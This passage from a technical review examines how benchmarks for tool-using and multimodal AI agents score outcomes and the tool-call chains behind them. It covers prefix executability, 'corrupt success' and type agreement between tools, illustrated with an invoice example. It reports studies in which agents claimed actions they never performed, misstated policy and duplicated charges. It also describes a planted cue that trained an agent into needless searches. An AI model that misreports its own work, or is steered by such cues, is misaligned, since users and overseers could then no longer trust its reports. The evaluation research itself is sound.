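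Agent-X has 828 tasks with images and videos, and 14 tools. It relies more on judgement by a model, GPT-4o, which assesses whether each step refers to the right thing in the image, whether the tested model chose the right tool, and whether the tool's inputs and outputs are appropriate. o4-mini had the highest final-answer accuracy, at 45%.

High scores for the steps did not guarantee good answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.84 out of 1 for using tools correctly but got only 4% of its final answers right. Formatting was part of the problem, since 755 of the 1,695 errors that Ashraf and colleagues counted for this model were arguments in invalid JSON, the text format used for tool calls. They also count several tool calls in one step as a formatting error. M³-Bench, by contrast, lowers a model's score for needlessly spreading independent calls over several steps.

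### Every check must pass

An evaluator can check much more in a file than in a short answer. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks in customer service and creative work, and provides 324 MCP tools. In one task, the agent designs a welcome presentation for a hotel from a template.

Each task has its own checking program. Some checks concern the format of the output. In others, a judge model examines images or other content. A third group concerns the tools, and can use the log of calls or repeat a query to see whether the agent's information was correct. Let e_j be 1 if check j passes and 0 if it fails. With m checks, the score for a task is

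S = e₁ × e₂ × … × e_m

so a single failure makes the whole task a failure.

For the invoice, the checks could require the right amount in dollars, exactly one new row and an exchange rate from the rate service. The run with the made-up rate and the run with the duplicate row would then both fail, even though their final answers got full marks.

The rule also makes scores fall quickly as the number of checks grows. An agent that passes each of ten independent checks 90% of the time would complete only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its tasks. M³-Bench gives partial credit, so a score of 0.41 there would not be comparable to 41% on TOBench. TOBench's total alone also doesn't distinguish an agent that narrowly misses one requirement from one that does nothing.

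TOBench is meant to have agents inspect and revise their work. Its tools can turn presentations, spreadsheets and documents into images, so an agent can make a file, look at it, fix what is wrong and look again. Qwen3.5-Plus did best, completing 41% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each completed 32%. People completed 94%. With only 100 tasks, the margin on the top score is about ±10 points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be a sampling effect.

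Agents often made a plausible edit and stopped without looking at the result, or checked only the file's metadata. In one run, the agent never looked at its finished presentation, where some elements overlapped. In another, it failed to line up a speech transcript with the video and picked the wrong frame. Liu and colleagues also found many simpler errors, such as calling the wrong tool or passing invalid arguments. Stronger models made fewer of these, and more of their remaining errors involved understanding images or checking the final result.

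TOBench mostly tests whether the final file is good. Inspecting the layout makes a good file easier to produce, but an agent that gets the layout right the first time can pass without inspecting it, unless one of the task's checks requires it to. In their survey, Chen and colleagues do not count a check as verification if only the evaluator performs it. They add that benchmarks that give agents feedback after an action rarely require the agents to judge whether the action succeeded.

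### Models help write and mark the tests

Gemini 3.0 Pro, which has the highest accuracy on VTC-Bench, drafted all of the benchmark's reference trajectories, and researchers then checked them. The drafts don't directly affect its accuracy, which depends on the answers, but reference trajectories in Gemini's own style could make its length error smaller. In M³-Bench, one model produces a run and another turns it into a cleaner reference trajectory before people review it. Human review should catch invalid calls but is less likely to reveal that a very different tool chain would also have worked.

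Models also do much of the marking. Wei and colleagues had three judge models and human experts mark the same Gemini 3 Pro runs. The judges' totals for the image checks ranged from 63.3% to 65.6%, compared with 64.8% for the experts. This agreement supports the overall score, but it is weaker evidence that the judges were right about any particular step, because a wrongly passed check and a wrongly failed one cancel out in the total.

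### Working tools and a fresh start

Benchmark makers often try to remove the tool failures that agents would meet in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues left out unstable tools. Liu and colleagues kept only 100 tasks from about 200 good cases because some MCP tools were not reliable enough to complete the rest. They also improved the error handling of many tools so that agents would get more helpful messages. These decisions make the results easier to reproduce and prevent agents from losing points for failures outside their control. But they also make a high score weak evidence of how well an agent would cope with an unreliable tool or an unhelpful error message.

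For tasks that involve generating an image, Agent-X scores the inputs that the model gives to the image generator and assumes that accurate inputs lead to a suitable image. If the generator returned the wrong picture, the score would not change. VTC-Bench gives working tools difficult inputs, such as hazy, dark or rotated images. These do not test what a model does when a tool returns a wrong result.

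The five benchmarks test memory even less. M³-Bench keeps files that later steps in the same task may need, and TOBench's tools include a memory server with nine functions. But TOBench currently gives the agent the whole request at once, and none of the five tests whether an agent wrongly uses information from one task in another.

The table compares the five benchmarks. "No" means that the paper describes no such check or test.

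| Benchmark | Executable tools | Dependent steps | Checked arguments | Checked intermediate results | Injected faults | Memory across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTC-Bench | 32 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| M³-Bench | 232 | Yes | By text similarity | Partly, by model judges | No | No |
| Agent-X | 14 | In some tasks | By a model judge | By a model judge | No | No |
| Agentic-MME | 17 | Yes, except in the easiest tasks | Against the human solution | Images and search results | No | No |
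| TOBench | 324 | In many tasks | Where a task's checks require it | Where a task's checks require it | No | No |

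## How often does a successful outcome hide a faulty chain?

The clearest counts of faults inside successful runs come from agents that work with text and structured data, not images. The share of an agent's successful runs that contain a fault ranges from zero to more than nine in ten. The agents differ and researchers disagree about what counts as a fault, so these figures do not estimate a single underlying rate.

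### Three text-based benchmarks

Much of this work builds on three benchmarks, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and ToolSandbox. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Its third version includes conversations with several requests, and some of these conversations lack a function or parameter that the agent needs. ToolSandbox has tools that change stored data, such as a contact list, and a simulated user who responds to the agent. ToolSandbox also specifies conditions that a run must meet along the way and others that it must avoid.

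In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. It talks to a simulated customer, follows written company rules and changes a database. The score depends largely on whether the database ends up in the right state. Newer versions are called τ²-Bench and τ³-bench.

### Valid up to step k

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measure how far a run gets before its first invalid call. They count a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its schema, any earlier results it refers to exist and have the right type, and the current state allows the action. A run is valid up to step k if every call so far was executable. Let V_j be 1 if call j is executable in the state that the earlier calls left behind, and 0 if it isn't. Then

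E_k = V₁ × V₂ × … × V_k

is 1 for as long as the run stays valid. After one invalid call it is 0 for the rest of the run, even if every later call works.

Three measures follow from this:

- First-error depth is the position of the first invalid call. For a run of T calls with no invalid call, it is T + 1.
- The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs with no invalid call.
- The recovery rate is the share of runs with an invalid call that still succeed.

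A program replays the calls to find the first error, so these measures need neither a model judge nor a reference trajectory.

Three short runs on the invoice illustrate the measures. Suppose the text reader can find the total in the whole photo, so five calls are enough: rotate, read, parse, convert and write.

| Run | What happens | First-error depth | Executable throughout | Right amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
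| A | All five calls work, and the row shows $1,375. | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| B | The rotation works, but the call to the text reader names a file that does not exist. The model reads the total from the photo itself, converts it and writes $1,375. | 2 | No | Yes |
| C | All five calls run, but the parser uses American number formats, and the row shows $1.38. | 6 | Yes | No |

The trajectory executability rate is 2/3 and the recovery rate is 1/1. Final-answer accuracy is also 2/3, but runs A and B pass on accuracy, while A and C pass on executability. Run B succeeded only because the model could read the photo unaided. With a photo it couldn't read, the same mistake would probably have made the run fail.

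Rezaeian and colleagues also average the share of each run that comes before the first error. That share is 1 for A and C and 1/4 for B, so the average is 0.75. A run that breaks at the last call scores higher than one that breaks at the first.

Every success either comes from a fully executable run or follows an invalid call. If q is the trajectory executability rate, s is the success rate among fully executable runs and r is the recovery rate, then

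P(success) = qs + (1 − q)r

For the three invoice runs, the success rate is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. An agent can therefore have a high success rate because it makes few invalid calls, or because it makes many and usually recovers.

### Right outcomes after invalid calls

Rezaeian and colleagues tested both possibilities with GPT-5.4 and two older models. They used 200 tasks each from BFCL and ToolSandbox, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench. The table gives the GPT-5.4 results for three kinds of agent. The first chooses each call as it goes. The second writes a plan before it starts and receives that plan as an instruction during the run. The third also writes a plan, but before making any calls it has a model check the plan against the tool schemas, state and data dependencies, and then revises it.

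| Benchmark | Agent | Tasks solved | Runs executable throughout | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | No plan | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| BFCL | Plan | 94% | 47% | 88% |
| BFCL | Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 0% |
| ToolSandbox | No plan | 59% | 74% | 27% |
| ToolSandbox | Plan | 69% | 48% | 73% |
| ToolSandbox | Checked plan | 63% | 94% | 15% |
| τ³-bench | No plan | 43% | 95% | 22% |
| τ³-bench | Plan | 51% | 93% | 25% |
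| τ³-bench | Checked plan | 46% | 93% | 27% |

On BFCL, the agent with an unchecked plan solved 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of its runs were executable throughout. Essentially all of those runs succeeded, as did about 88% of the rest (0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.94), so about half of the successes came after an invalid call. With Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, 138 of the 148 successes came after an invalid call. The GPT-5.4 agent without a plan also made invalid calls, but it never recovered from one on BFCL, so none of its successes there included an invalid call.

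Checking the plan first doubled the share of executable runs on BFCL, from 47% to 94%, but left the success rate unchanged, so anyone who looked only at success would have missed the improvement. On ToolSandbox, checking had a similar effect on executability, but the success rate was six points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who compared only success rates on ToolSandbox would choose the agent that skips the check, even though fewer of its runs are executable.

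Checking didn't help on τ³-bench, where nearly all runs were already executable. In a separate test where both versions started from the same plans, checking with GPT-5.4 raised executability by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.0. It also used about 40,700 more tokens and took almost three minutes longer per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that customers' replies can make a plan written in advance outdated, though they did not test this. Even on BFCL, the improvement may not come entirely from the checks, because the agent with a checked plan also used more computation.

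On τ³-bench, executability would be a poor substitute for checking the outcome. The agent without a plan solved only 43% of the tasks, although 95% of its runs were executable. Only 7 of its roughly 93 failed runs contained an invalid call. In the others, every call ran, as in run C.

### When the reply is right and the records are wrong

An agent's final message may describe work that the agent did not do, or did twice. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tests for this with 555 customer-service and business tasks. The agents use structured tools and don't have to interpret images. Each task has its own checks, which can cover the reply, the tool calls, their arguments and order, the final records, and actions or changes that the task forbids. A run succeeds only if it passes every check for its task. The sixteen systems tested had success rates between 64.3% and 83.6%.

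For four of the systems, Banerjee and colleagues also calculated a score based only on the reply. It was 10.5 to 11.0 points higher than the full score. Given the range of the full scores, roughly 11% to 15% of the runs that looked successful from the reply were failures.

In one of these runs, the agent carried out a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was acceptable, and it made the required calls in the right order. Only the check on the final records caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

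Most of the gap came from missing or wrong actions. When Banerjee and colleagues added the check on required calls to the check on replies, 45 to 50 more tasks failed, or about 8 to 9 points. They added this check before the check on final records, so its count may include failures that both checks would have caught.

Checking only for forbidden behaviour would also miss many failures, since an agent that does nothing breaks few rules. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of runs but fully succeeded in only 66.8%.

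### "Corrupt success"

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench. To count as a clean success, a run had to pass the benchmark's own test and meet six further conditions:

- The agent's actions followed company policy.
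- Its statements about policy were true.
- Its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
- It reported data from the tools accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one of the six conditions, depending on the model and the type of task. When only successes that met all six conditions were counted, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi's from 61% to 27% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral behind Kimi. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

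These percentages are much higher than the one from CRM-Agent-Bench, partly because the conditions cover more than tool use. An agent can make every call correctly and still misstate the refund policy. In Mistral's successful airline runs, 55% of the violations were false statements about policy or data. GPT-5's violations more often concerned its actions. Breaches of policy made up 35%, and mismatches between what it said and did made up 19%. For example, it would promise an action after the customer confirmed it and then never make the call. Every violation also counts equally, so a slightly wrong description of a rule counts as much as a forbidden refund.

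GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with 94% to 95% of the verdicts for each model. The review suggests that few of these verdicts were wrong, but it does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed in the runs it passed.

The benchmark itself produced some accidental successes. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some tasks also left out legitimate ways to help the customer.

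### Wrong steps in successful runs

Human labels give another estimate. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. The runs came from five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They were shown labels from three language models but told to check each step themselves. When a separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, it agreed with the original annotators' labels on 84.1% of the steps.

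In successful runs, 3.8% of steps were wrong on BFCL and 8.0% on τ²-Bench. The share was higher on two question-answering benchmarks, at 12.4% on GAIA and 14.0% on HotpotQA. In failed runs, it was between 31.9% and 64.6%. A successful τ²-Bench run had 12.6 steps on average, which works out to about one wrong step per run. These wrong steps may be concentrated in a minority of runs, because the labelling rules also count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects it.

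A low share of wrong steps can also be misleading. Of the five models, the one that completed the fewest tasks had a relatively high share of correct steps because it often gave up before making more mistakes.

Fan and colleagues also tested how well models can do the annotators' job. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, agreed with the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs, so relying on it could easily lead to blaming the wrong call. The two judge models they examined more closely also too often marked wrong steps as correct.

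### Does the chain matter if the outcome is right?

A faulty chain that still gives the right answer arguably matters little when the task is a single question, the answer can be checked, and the run has no outside effects. If the spreadsheet contains the right amount, the user has little reason to care that the agent first asked for a file that did not exist. The fault matters more when the agent changes something, when calls cost money, or when the same agent will do the job again.

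Some side effects, such as the doubled loyalty points, are visible to anyone who checks all the final records, so they are outcome failures in a wider sense. Someone raising the objection can account for these cases by asking for better outcome checks, which benchmarks should have. But some actions can't be undone, or leave no trace in the records that a benchmark compares. An agent that emails an invoice to the wrong client and then to the right one has completed the task, but it has also disclosed one client's data to another.

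Needless calls can also leave the answer almost unchanged. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a text-based agent on 500 factual questions that benefit from a web search and 500 maths problems that benefit from running code. In one version, they added a label resembling a web index entry to every factual question. The agent learned to search when it saw the label, even on maths problems.

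On a set of school-level maths problems, the label raised the rate of searches from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Scoring only the answers would miss nearly all of these unnecessary searches. It would be more likely to detect the effect of a different cue, which raised searches by only 9.5 points on the same problems, while accuracy fell by almost 12 points. The experiment used artificial cues and a small training set, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

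Faults in a chain, such as an invented exchange rate, should also help predict whether an answer is right, and some evidence suggests they do. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight runs on GAIA tasks. The models first chose a run by predicting which ones had succeeded. When they also used their judgements of the individual steps, accuracy rose for all five models tested, including from 56.6% to 64.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

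Even strict success in one run doesn't guarantee success in the next. Banerjee and colleagues ran their benchmark three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leading system, passed 85.5% of tasks on average but only 78.2% in all three rounds. Repeated runs show this unreliability without any analysis of the chain, but they don't show which call needs fixing.

### Does checking the chain punish valid alternatives?

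Another objection is that the chain matters but may be impossible to score fairly. Most tasks have several good solutions, and a benchmark with one reference trajectory penalises the others. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in GTA, the multimodal benchmark with questions such as the price of the soda in a photo. GTA records one solution per question, but many questions have others, and annotating them all would be too expensive.

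Their alternative, TRACE, stores each tool call and its result in an "evidence bank". A judge model then decides which results the answer needed, whether the agent's reasoning follows from the evidence so far, and whether the agent reacts sensibly to an unavailable tool. Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on correct, efficient GTA solutions that differed only in the order of the calls, so an ideal method would give each an efficiency score of 100. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, TRACE averaged 96.9. PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the previous ones, averaged 84.0.

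TRACE still restricts which routes it accepts, because it counts a thought as a hallucination if the thought relies on knowledge outside the evidence bank, even if that knowledge is correct. In run B, no tool had returned the invoice total, so TRACE would probably mark the model's own correct reading of the photo as a hallucination.

Executability avoids this problem and doesn't need a judge. A model that uses all seven tools gets full marks, and so does one that reads the invoice directly and makes only two valid calls, one to convert the amount and one to write it. The order of the calls matters only if one call depends on another.

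But first-error depth can overstate harmless mistakes. In one example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a contact by giving a phone number instead of the contact's identifier. The tool rejects the call and nothing changes, so the agent looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The run's first-error depth is 1, the same as if the first call had done damage. Fan and colleagues' neutral label is better suited to some kinds of exploration, such as trying a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable. However, people or models have to apply that label.

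Judging executability also requires explicit rules and access to the state of the environment. Rezaeian and colleagues point out that an agent sees only part of the state on websites and in graphical interfaces, so an evaluator may have to estimate whether an action was possible.

The objection is therefore right about exact matching, but it doesn't justify scoring only the answer. A benchmark can check that the calls were executable, that the final state is right and that nothing forbidden happened, without prescribing a particular sequence of calls. Checks on required calls need more care. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that at least one solution passes the checks for each task, but not that every reasonable solution would.

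### Evidence from image tools

There is less direct evidence for multimodal agents, and much of it concerns small or older models. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two open models that can crop images, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photos. For each correct answer, GPT-4o judged whether any of the model's crops showed the object the question was about. At least one crop showed it for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. For the rest, about half of all correct answers, the model had cropped the wrong part of the photo.

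These models also see the full photo, so they may have found the object there. Hou and colleagues think the models often guessed from clues in the text, such as the answer options. In either case, the crop did not supply the evidence for the answer.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents needed their tools. It compared two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with versions that could not use tools and with a model trained without them. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable in at least one of the two settings without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. In one run, one of the agents was asked what a glove was made of and wrote code that only reloaded the original photo. The model trained without tools answered the same question correctly on its first try.

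Guo and colleagues also compared each agent's answers with and without tool access on the problems where it had called a tool. For DeepEyesV2, tools corrected 9.3% of the answers and turned 9.4% from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. These changes almost cancel out in the final scores. Some answers might have changed in a repeat run anyway, so the tools may not have caused every change. An unnecessary call can also be valid, so the overlap of 93% to 96% does not measure how many chains are faulty.

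Kim and colleagues' results on GTA suggest that multimodal agents with the same accuracy can have different weaknesses. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both scored about 53%. When they chose a fake tool that returned an error, GPT-4.1 switched to a sensible alternative 81% of the time, compared with 63% for o3-mini. But o3-mini made fewer claims unsupported by the evidence.

*AgroTools* (2026), a multimodal benchmark for agriculture, has a mode that scores the choice of tool and the arguments separately from the final answer. This mode compares each step with a reference trajectory and limits the effect of earlier errors. When the model has to carry out the whole task itself, the benchmark scores only the answer. It can therefore show that a model is good at individual steps and at answers, but not whether the model's own chain was sound.

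Prefix executability alone would not close this gap for images. A call that crops the wrong part of a photo uses an available tool, fits the schema and returns a real image. All of the correct V* answers with misplaced crops would count as fully executable if their calls ran without errors.

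## What would a test of type agreement between tools have to check?

Two tools agree in type when one returns what the next needs. A test has to compare the first tool's output with the input the next tool requires, and it can do so at five levels.

### Five levels of agreement

| Level | What has to agree | Example of a mismatch on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Syntax and fields | The request is well formed and has every required field | The box has three numbers instead of four |
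| 2. Data type | Number, text, list and so on | The amount arrives as the text "1250", but the converter needs a number |
| 3. Medium and encoding | Image, audio or text, and the file format | The text reader opens PNG images but gets a PDF |
| 4. Meaning | Unit, coordinate frame, colour order, sampling rate, number format | The box is in fractions, but the crop tool needs pixels |
| 5. Identity | The right object, in the right version | The box belongs to the sideways photo |

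Each level requires the checker to have more information. For levels 1 and 2, the value and the next tool's schema are enough. At level 3, the checker may have to open the file, since a name ending in ".png" does not guarantee a PNG image. At level 4, the value alone is often not enough because 1250, for example, could be euros or dollars, so the checker needs a declaration from the tool that produced it. Level 5 requires a record of where the value came from.

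A mismatch at a higher level is not always worse. Any program can turn the text "1250" into a number, and it can convert fractions to pixels almost as easily if it knows the size of the image. Mismatches at levels 4 and 5 are dangerous because they raise no error. If a speech recogniser treats a recording with 16,000 samples per second as one with 8,000, it gives a word spoken at 12 seconds a time stamp of 24 seconds, which looks normal.

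Whether a name identifies the right entity can depend on when it is used. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a facility that changes operator while a saved plan still names the previous one. A notice meant for the current operator then goes to the wrong organisation, although the plan contains a real name in the right field.

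An MCP output schema usually covers levels 1 and 2, and the media type on a linked file covers part of level 3. Developers can add more to the schema, such as a "unit" field whose only permitted value is "pixel". But each check uses only one tool's schema, so two tools can both pass without anything comparing their units.

### Two mismatches on the invoice

Suppose the upright image is 3,000 pixels wide and 4,000 high. The detector returns the box (0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.85), which gives the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the image's width and height. The crop tool needs the same edges in pixels:

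left = 0.60 × 3,000 = 1,800  
top = 0.80 × 4,000 = 3,200  
right = 0.90 × 3,000 = 2,700  
bottom = 0.85 × 4,000 = 3,400

If the model passes the fractions on unchanged, it requests an area less than a third of a pixel wide in the top left corner. Some crop tools would return an error, but one that rounds outwards would return a valid single-pixel image. The first tool's output and the crop tool's input both satisfy a schema that requires four numbers.

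A schema that required whole numbers would reject the fractions, but it would miss a very similar mistake. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multimodal system whose detector reports boxes to the model on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On that scale, the invoice box is (600, 800, 900, 850). These are whole numbers and valid pixel positions, so a crop tool that works in pixels would accept them and cut a small strip from the upper left of the page, although the total is at the lower right. The system also stores the boxes in pixels for use in code, so a single run can contain the same box in both forms.

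A box in the correct units is still wrong if it belongs to another image, and checking that it fits inside the image won't always catch the mistake. Suppose the detector searched the sideways photo, which is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, but the crop tool uses the upright image, which is 3,000 pixels wide. If the photo needs a clockwise quarter turn, the total is at (3200, 300, 3400, 1200) in the sideways photo. This box is outside the upright image, so the check would catch the mistake. If the user held the phone the other way and the photo needs an anticlockwise turn, the total is at (600, 1800, 800, 2700). This box fits inside the upright image, so the check passes and the crop tool returns a tall strip from the left side.

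The other mismatch turns "1.250,00" into $1.38. An American parser treats the comma as a thousands separator and drops it, which leaves "1.25000", or 1.25. The result is a positive number correctly labelled as euros, so a schema that requires a number and a currency accepts it, and every later hand-over is valid.

American notation doesn't allow a comma after the decimal point, so a strict parser would return an error for this text, and only a lenient one would produce 1.25. If the invoice gave the total as "1.250", even a strict parser would accept it, because that text is valid in both formats, with values that differ by a factor of a thousand.

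### What tool graphs and datatypes cover

Some benchmarks already use types to decide which tools can follow one another. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on planning chains of tools, including tools for images, audio and video. It links two tools in a graph if the output type of one matches the input type of the other. GPT-4 then wrote user requests to fit small pieces of the graph.

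The graphs link many pairs of tools. The graph of 23 AI models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, has 225 links, or 44% of all ordered pairs of different tools. The graph of 40 multimedia tools has 449 links, or 29%. In a third graph, which covers 40 everyday services such as web search and shopping, links represent only order, and all 1,560 possible pairs are linked.

A resource type such as "image" or "text" belongs to level 3. Checking it prevents a model from sending a sound file to a crop tool, but the text reader and the American parser would still pass because their types match. TaskBench also uses the graph to build its tasks, so in the sampled chains with resource links, all linked pairs match by TaskBench's own definition. These chains can test whether a model finds a valid combination, but not whether it notices an invalid one.

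*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found schema types too coarse for choosing which tools to chain, since two text fields may be unrelated. For 993 text-based and data tools from 240 MCP servers, a language model read the descriptions and schemas of each candidate pair and judged whether one tool's output could serve as the other's input. The resulting graph has about 83,000 links, or 8% of all ordered pairs. This share is lower than TaskBench's, but the tools are different, so the gap doesn't measure how much the closer reading improved the links.

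Lu and colleagues say they chose their design partly because schema types are coarse, but their pilot didn't test how well a graph built from those types would work. In the pilot, a model chose tools at random without any graph, and nearly all the resulting tasks needed only one call. This shows only that random choice rarely produces chains.

A link in Firefly can also mean either that one tool's output fits the next tool as it is or that it needs a transformation first. That is reasonable for finding chains to explore, but a test of type agreement has to separate the two cases, because the detector and the crop tool can work together only if something multiplies the detector's fractions by the image size.

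*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific types. It has 327 text-only retail tasks and 1,665 tools, all built from 56 named datatypes such as person_name and purchase_status. One tool might take a product name and a store name and return an inventory status. A person's name and a store's name are both text but have different types here, which brings part of level 4 into the type system.

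During a run, the benchmark keeps a set of the datatypes that the agent has obtained. After a successful call to tool τ, the set becomes

D_(t+1) = D_t ∪ D_out(τ)

where D_out(τ) contains the datatypes that the tool returns. A datatype check makes sure that the final answer comes from a valid tool result, so the agent can't simply guess. The set contains the names of datatypes, not their values. By itself, it could show that the agent had obtained a refund status but not whose refund it was. The comparison with the expected answer may reveal such a mix-up, but only at the end.

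The type check in prefix executability depends on the same detail: with a single type called "box", it would accept the unscaled fractions.

### What typed languages guarantee

Programming languages offer stronger guarantees, because a type checker can examine a whole chain before any of it runs. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small formal language for combining text-based agents. In this language, if one part turns type A into type B and another turns B into C, chaining them turns A into C. If the first part's output type differs from the second part's input type, the combination is invalid.

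Liu proves that a well-typed agent either produces a value of the promised type or stops at a "guard", a yes-or-no test that a developer has added. Liu also proves that a loop with a limit of n steps ends within n steps. A proof checker has verified these results, but they assume that every model and tool call returns something, so they do not cover a service that never responds.

The guarantee says little about the invoice, because λ_A gives all model inputs and outputs one type, text, and treats tools as functions from text to text. The text reader and the parser both have the type

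text → text

so any order of the two is valid, and so is any number format. A developer could add a guard that compares the total with the item prices, but the type system would not require one. Liu leaves even the condition that an output must be valid JSON to future work.

In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its actions as code in the programming language Scala. The compiler checks each piece of code in the context of the surrounding program and rejects the whole piece if it finds an error. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code before the subtraction runs, so the balance stays at 100. In the invoice example, a type error in the last step could likewise stop the code before it changed the spreadsheet.

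How much the compiler catches depends on the types that the developer has defined. In simplified Scala, the detector and the crop tool could look like this:

```scala
case class RelativeBox(left: Double, top: Double,
                       right: Double, bottom: Double)
case class PixelBox(left: Int, top: Int,
                    right: Int, bottom: Int)

def locate(image: Image): RelativeBox
def toPixels(box: RelativeBox, image: Image): PixelBox
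def crop(image: Image, box: PixelBox): Image
```

The compiler would reject `crop(upright, locate(upright))`, because the crop tool needs a PixelBox. If both tools used plain lists of numbers, the same call would pass. The compiler would also accept `crop(upright, toPixels(locate(sideways), sideways))`, where the box has the right units but comes from the wrong image, because these types describe a box's format and not which image it came from.

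Zhao and colleagues suggest refinement types as a next step. These add a condition to an ordinary type, such as an upper limit on a number. Such a condition could require the box to lie inside the image, but it would still miss the error with the photo that needed an anticlockwise turn.

### When the next consumer is the model

A tool's result often goes to the model first, so its form also has to suit the model. OpenVLHarness has a failure category, "unusable", for results that are correct but in a form the model can't use, such as raw arrays, unexplained coordinates or too many detections at once.

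Zhou and colleagues used the model Kimi K3 to label the main cause of each of 9,893 failed runs by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal model, on 22 benchmarks. Its labels matched human annotators' labels on 92% of a sample of 100. Unusable results and usable results that Qwen3-VL-8B ignored together accounted for 3% to 8% of failures, depending on the type of task. They report the two causes as one figure, so unusable results alone account for a smaller share.

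This low share comes from a system designed to prevent the problem. OpenVLHarness turns a detector's output into a picture with numbered regions, a short description and a list of boxes with their scale, and keeps the underlying data for later tools. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the tools, it averaged 40.8% without this layer and 44.2% with it. On general questions about images, adding the tools without the layer lowered the score from 58.0% to 52.4%, and including the layer raised it to 56.1%. The layer also includes fuller tool schemas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presenting results better.

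A test of type agreement has to allow for the fact that a hand-over can have two valid forms at once. The model may need a picture with labels, while the next program needs the exact numbers. If the orchestrator passes a value separately, a benchmark that checks only the text in the transcript could miss it, whether the value is correct or wrong.

### A test unit for type agreement

A benchmark primitive for type agreement needs a producer, a consumer and a declared contract for each. The contract extends the schema with the facts from levels 3 to 5. For the detector, it could contain:

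```json
{ "tool": "locate_total",
  "returns": {
    "box": {
      "data_type": "list of 4 numbers",
      "order": ["left", "top", "right", "bottom"],
      "unit": "fraction of image size",
      "origin": "top left",
      "refers_to": "input image" } } }
```

The crop tool's contract would have the same fields, with "pixel" as the unit. The test then passes a value from the producer and checks what the consumer receives. A correct response is to accept the value as it is, convert it, or reject it.

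| Producer returns | Consumer needs | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel box for the upright image | A pixel box for the upright image | Accept |
| A box in fractions, with the image size | A pixel box for the same image | Convert to (1800, 3200, 2700, 3400) |
| A pixel box as two corners | One corner, a width and a height | Convert to (1800, 3200, 900, 200) |
| "1.250,00" in European format | Text in American format | Convert to "1,250.00" |
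| A box for the sideways photo, with the angle of the turn | A box for the upright image | Convert by turning the box |
| "1.250", with no sign of the format | A number | Reject |
| A box for another client's invoice | A box for this invoice | Reject |

A system should convert a value only when it has enough information to do so. The benchmark's makers must therefore check that every convertible pair comes with the necessary facts, and that no pair marked for rejection can be resolved from a clue elsewhere. For instance, if another line on the invoice showed "85,00 €", a model could infer what "1.250" means.

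Matching and mismatched pairs should use the same values wherever possible. For example, the box (600, 800, 900, 850) could be in pixels in one item and on the 0-to-1,000 scale in another. A system that always rescales boxes would fail the first item, and one that never rescales them would fail the second.

The pass rule follows from the right response:

- **Accept:** the consumer runs with the original value.
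- **Convert:** the consumer runs with the correct converted value, within a stated tolerance, such as one pixel for a box or zero cents for an amount.
- **Reject:** the consumer does not run with the value, and the record of the run identifies the mismatch.

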